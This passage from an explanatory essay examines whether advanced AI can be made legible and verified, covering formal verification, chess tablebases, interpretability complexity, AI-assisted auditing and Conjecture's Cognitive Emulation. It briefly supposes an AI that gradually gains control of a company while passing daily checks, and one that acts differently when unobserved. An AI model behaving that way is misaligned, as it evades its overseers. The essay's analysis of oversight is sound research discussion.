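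The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software, hardware designs and models. For the first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In a 2026 funding call, the programme sought teams to build the most ambitious security-critical systems they can verify today, and other teams to attack them. It ends in late 2027.

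The new plan is more realistic, but a verified firewall only protects a waterworks from a powerful AI, whereas a gatekeeper would have limited what the AI could do. The firewall doesn't make the AI any more aligned or legible. Both plans need readable specifications. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases, such as a valve that takes two seconds to close.

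### The physical world, harm and broken sensors

Critics with experience of formal verification doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of the physical world. Biology, for example, has no complete set of rules from which to prove things. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples is an AI that approves a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful uses is provably low. Such a proof requires a model of how molecules cause disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes modelling biology this precisely as far beyond the state of the art.

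Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee appropriately weaker. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

The reply about dangerous AI is weaker than it looks, because a proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that nobody can read. Every other approach relies on assumptions too, but that shows only that they have the same problem. If a proof honestly accounted for uncertainty about biology, the proven limit on risk might be 60 per cent, which would be correct but too high to be useful.

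People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having the world model allow for everything a person might do, then proving that the specification holds in every case. This method works for the pump. Even if the patient can press a button for more painkiller, the valve closes at the threshold however often they press it. The method doesn't work for a chatbot, because someone could respond to almost any advice by doing something harmful, so almost no advice could be proved safe.

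Harm itself is similarly hard to specify. The pump's limit of 10 milligrams is only a proxy for it. A patient with failing kidneys might be in danger at 6 milligrams, and a pump that delivers nothing satisfies the specification while the patient suffers. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that proxies can fail when a capable system optimises for them. They suggest cautious rules that forbid more than necessary, rules for the whole system where its parts are hard to specify, and AI that looks for cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. They also point out that most other approaches to alignment need a formal statement of what the AI should do. But a wrong statement is a bigger problem for an approach that promises proof, because people are likely to trust a proven system more than a tested one.

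Even a good model and a good specification need accurate inputs, and a proof can't establish that the data are true. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors with provable accuracy and devices that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. These would make attacks harder, and people have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their hardware. But a proof about a sensor also relies on a model of the physical world. If nobody included an accidental fault in the model, such as an air bubble in the pump's tube, the proof doesn't cover it. Monitoring during use handles such faults better, provided the backup doesn't depend on the same sensor.

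### What can be proved today

The objections are much weaker when the world model is small. Software is the best case, because a computer's rules are exact and its designers know them. Engineers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct long before AI could help. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken an enormous amount of skilled work, which vericoding could reduce.

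| Task | What the specification must cover | What the world model must cover | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in to a computer | No access without valid credentials | The hardware and the attacker's abilities | Feasible now for important components |
| Infusion pump | A maximum dose | The sensor and the valve | Feasible now, with monitoring |
| Refusing to make listed pathogens | A list of DNA sequences | The machine that makes DNA | Probably feasible, but misses new pathogens |
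| Self-driving car | Traffic rules and the avoidance of collisions | Other drivers, pedestrians and weather | Partial, for stated situations and with a backup |
| General advice | No harmful advice | What every reader might do with it | No adequate model or specification |

Developers can move some tasks up this table by giving the AI less freedom. For example, a machine that refuses the sequences on a list needs no theory of disease, unlike one that judges every new sequence. But this limits what the AI can do, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that replacing generally capable AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive. Tegmark would address this with a law that bans artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits.

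Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI's actions for only a short time and then verifying the system again. A car's next five seconds are far easier to model than its next year. This approach works if every harmful course of action includes a step that is visibly unsafe within the short period. A car about to hit a wall meets this condition, but an AI that slowly gains control of a company might not, since each contract it signs could satisfy the specification for that day.

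## Whether people can follow a system more capable than they are

Every route to legibility so far produces something for a person to read, such as a circuit, a list of concepts, a program or a specification. The most general objection to the aim is that as systems improve, reading these may no longer be enough to understand them. A very capable system could consist entirely of readable parts and still be too large for anyone to understand. It could also rely on ideas that no person has.

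### A perfect player that nobody can follow

An endgame tablebase is a database of every chess position with a small number of pieces. For each position it gives the result of perfect play, and in some versions the number of moves until checkmate. Software builds the database backwards, first listing all the positions in which White has checkmated Black, then those from which White can checkmate in one move, then those in which every move by Black leads to one of these, and so on.

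The chess endgame tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions. Anyone can check a single entry by comparing it with its neighbours. If an entry gives mate in three for White, White must have a move after which every Black reply allows mate in two or fewer, and no move that forces mate sooner.

These small steps can add up to very long wins that are hard to understand. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that tables from 2012 contain a forced mate in 549 moves, the longest with up to seven pieces. The eight-piece tables are incomplete, but Marc Bourzutschky has found a position that takes 584 moves just to reach mate or a won ending with fewer pieces. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some earlier long wins and found that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does. The table shows only that a move leads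 to the quickest mate, and the only support for that is more table entries.

People do understand the short procedure that produced the table, so they know exactly what its moves are for. That let them notice a fault without understanding any individual move. Many tables ignore the rule that a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some forced wins contain hundreds of such moves in a row, so they would be draws in a tournament.

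A large table can still have a short explanation. A king and queen against a lone king can stand in nearly 40,000 positions, but a beginner can learn in one lesson to drive the lone king to the edge of the board and checkmate it there. This method often takes more moves than following the table, but it wins. Nobody has found a similar method for the 549-move mate, and one may not exist.

### A billion clear lines

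A program with a billion lines of code, each as clear as a line can be, would take one person about 1,900 years to read at one minute per line without a break. A thousand people splitting the work could finish in about nine working years. Every line would then have a reader who understood it, but nobody would know what the whole program does.

This program is hard to understand only because of its size. Its ideas are all familiar, so more readers would help. But a few thousand numbers inside a chess network could represent an idea that nobody has a word for. More readers would not help with that, even though the numbers would fit on a few pages.

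An explanation can be local, covering one output, or global, covering what the system does in general. A programmer could follow the billion-line program through one short run and explain its result, but that local explanation wouldn't rule out a disaster in another run.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Some explanations are hard even for a computer to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this for models that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. It compares decision diagrams (which include decision trees), single weighted sums and neural networks with ReLU units.

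The score for poisonous mushrooms can serve as an example if every feature is simply present or absent:

score = 2 × white gills + 1 × ring on the stem + 4 × sac at the base − 3,

where a score of 0 or more means "poisonous". A mushroom with all three features scores 4. Without the sac it would still score 0, so at least two features have to change to reverse the answer. The sac alone is enough to settle it, because 4 − 3 = 1 whatever the other features are. And if a forager knows only that there is no sac, one of the four possible combinations of gills and ring leads to "poisonous".

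With three features, anyone can try every case. With 100 features there are about 10^30 possible mushrooms, so the software needs a shortcut. For a weighted sum, it can answer the first two questions by sorting the features by weight. The results for all three kinds of model are as follows:

| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
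| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Does a given set of features settle it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown features lead to "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this, unless a conjecture that most computer scientists accept turns out to be false.

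Networks do worst or tie for worst in every row, as most people would expect. It is more surprising that a question can be hard even for a decision tree. The path through a tree always gives a reason for the answer, but it may not be the shortest one. If the tree tests the ring before the sac, the path includes the ring even when the sac alone determines the answer. The difficulty of counting for weighted sums is less serious than the table suggests, because software can always get a good estimate quickly, which it can't do for networks. Barceló and colleagues also show, under further assumptions, that finding the smallest change is harder for a network with 36 layers than for one with 6.

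*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, applies complexity theory to the search for circuits. The logic puzzles that Katz and colleagues translated into networks show one reason this search is hard. A network can output 1 if its input solves a certain puzzle and 0 otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the smallest circuit that matches the network on every input is an empty one that always outputs 0. A method that always found the smallest circuit quickly would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly. Researchers avoid this problem by requiring a match only on a sample of inputs, but then they don't know what the circuit does on the others.

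Results like these rule out a fast method that works for every network, but the networks people train may be much easier cases, as the collision-warning networks were for verification. People can also often accept a reason that uses five features when three would be enough.

An explanation that is easy to compute may be useless to a person. For a weighted sum of 10,000 features, the smallest set that determines the output might contain 4,000 features. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to measure human understanding, and all their questions are about a model's output on a single input.

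### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still detect many human chess concepts in its network. This suggests that capable systems don't always develop ideas foreign to people.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess model, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85 per cent accurate in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as "alien", but another possible explanation is that the model has finished using these concepts by then and keeps only what it needs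 to choose a move.

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Similarly, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a search that starts from a guess about the algorithm can't discover one that nobody has specified. To avoid the limit on probes, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started with the lines of play that AlphaZero selected. They compared its activations along these lines with those along worse ones, and looked for directions that separated the two.

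The next two steps removed all but 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidate directions. To test whether a direction could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the direction was strongly active. They kept the direction only if this student then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed the 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's games could.

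Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the test was probably small. The percentages fit scores out of 12 for the first three players and out of 16 for the fourth. On those numbers, the fourth player solved one more puzzle after the teaching, and the group's total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so part of the gain could come from warming up or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style.

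The study shows that people can learn at least some ideas from a superhuman system. It is weaker evidence of how many they can learn, because the researchers had kept only the ideas that another student could learn. The directions they removed may have been mostly noise, or they may have included ideas that are too hard to teach. Picking the right move is also easier than explaining it. Someone who oversees an AI has to judge whether its reasons are good, and most overseers won't be among the best in the world at the AI's task.

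### Summaries of summaries

Large organisations deal with size by summarising, and the same could work for the billion-line program. Suppose someone writes one line of summary for every 100 lines of code, then summarises the summaries in the same way, until only 10 lines are left after four rounds. A reader who starts with those 10 and picks one line to expand at each level can reach any line of code after reading 10 + 4 × 100 = 410 lines.

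Each round of summarizing loses most of the detail. Suppose one line of code does something dangerous, and each summary has a 70 per cent chance of passing this on. After four rounds, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent. If it doesn't, a reader could still find the line by following the right branch down, but the top summary wouldn't show which branch that is.

Some faults arise from how branches interact. If one part of a hospital's program stores doses in milligrams and another reads them as micrograms, the patient gets a thousandth of the intended dose, even though "stores the dose" and "reads the dose" are both accurate summaries.

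A summary of a component is much safer if software can enforce it. An example is "Every dose leaving this component is in milligrams and at most 10". This summary leaves out almost everything about the component, but none of the omitted details can make it false. This is Russell's idea of deriving a system's properties from those of its components. It works for units and limits, but much less well for a summary such as "gives sensible advice".

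### AI systems that read for people

An AI system could read the more capable system on people's behalf. Language models already name Steerling's concepts and write rules for single weights, and OpenAI's researchers expect people to need such help with large circuits. An AI reader doesn't tire after 410 lines, and it might recognise an idea that people lack. But people would then have to trust the reader, which may be as opaque as the system it reads.

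How much people need to trust the reader depends on what it reports. If it reports that changing three words in a patient's record would make the system recommend a dangerous drug, a doctor can check by changing the words and running the system once. If it reports that no such change exists, checking may take more runs than any computer could manage. People can therefore use an untrusted reader to find faults, but they can't rely on it to show that a system has none unless the claim comes with a formal proof.

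Developers can also test the reader by hiding faults in systems and checking how many it finds. If it finds 95 out of 100, that is good evidence that it can find faults of the same kind, but not that it can find faults the developers couldn't have invented. If the reader and the system were trained similarly, they may share a fault, which the reader might then treat as normal.

A weaker model that reads a stronger system's work is itself easier for people to check. Small verifiers worked well in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used school math problems with known answers. A weaker model may understand an unfamiliar idea no better than a person does.

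### Building only what people can follow

Developers could also avoid the problem by building systems that reason only in ways people can follow. The AI company Conjecture proposed this in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Its goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences), meaning that people should know in advance what such a system can't do, even if its aims aren't perfect. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives the example of a system that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

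A system limited to steps people can follow wouldn't find the 549-move checkmate, since no such steps lead to it. But it could still be better than any person at many tasks, because people can follow much more reasoning than they can come up with themselves. A mathematician may need years to discover a proof that others can check in a week. The system could also take these steps faster than people and without getting tired. It would therefore need a limit on the number of steps as well, or its reasoning would become too long for people to follow, like a billion-line program.

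The proposal is hard to judge in more detail because Conjecture withheld most of the technical plan. Its stated reason was that its competitors were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. In the LessWrong discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader objected that the plan was disconnected from other safety research and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another thought that a really different approach was worth trying, given how little anyone knows about alignment.

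The idea later took a more commercial form. Conjecture's undated product page *Cognitive Emulation* recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating real workflows. Longterm Wiki lists a company roadmap from December 2024 that uses the name "Cognitive Software". Reliable office automation would be useful, but it falls far short of a general system whose reasoning people can follow. Competition is also a problem for any legible system, and a bigger one for this proposal, because it gives up the abilities that go beyond what people can follow.

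### Knowing what a system is for

People can judge a system's aims without understanding everything about it. For example, they know what a chess tablebase's moves are for even when they can't follow them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped for something similar with general AI.

Suppose the hospital uses the billion-line program to plan treatment. Its objective is only 20 lines long and selects the plan with the most expected recoveries. A person can read these lines in 20 minutes, but another part of the program determines what counts as a recovery. If that part counts every patient who doesn't return within 30 days as recovered, it will include people who die at home.

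The reader therefore also has to understand the parts that give the objective's terms their meaning. If there are three such terms and each depends on 10,000 lines, reading them at a minute per line takes about 500 hours. A hospital could pay for that, and it is far less than 1,900 years. The reader can skip the parts that only search for good plans, as long as those parts can't change the objective or its terms.

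This requires a system whose objective is represented separately from its other functions. Nobody has shown that a trained language model has such an objective, and its aims may instead be spread over many circuits that also do other things. The objective might also refer to concepts people lack, like AlphaZero's unnamed ones. The auditors would then have to learn those concepts first, as the grandmasters did, and might not succeed.

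Auditors could instead ask a few direct questions, such as whether the model would ever act differently if it knew that nobody could check. But a "no" would be a claim about every situation the model might meet. People can make such claims about a tablebase because the same short procedure produced every entry. They would need a comparable reason to believe that one account of a language model's aims holds everywhere, and training doesn't provide one.
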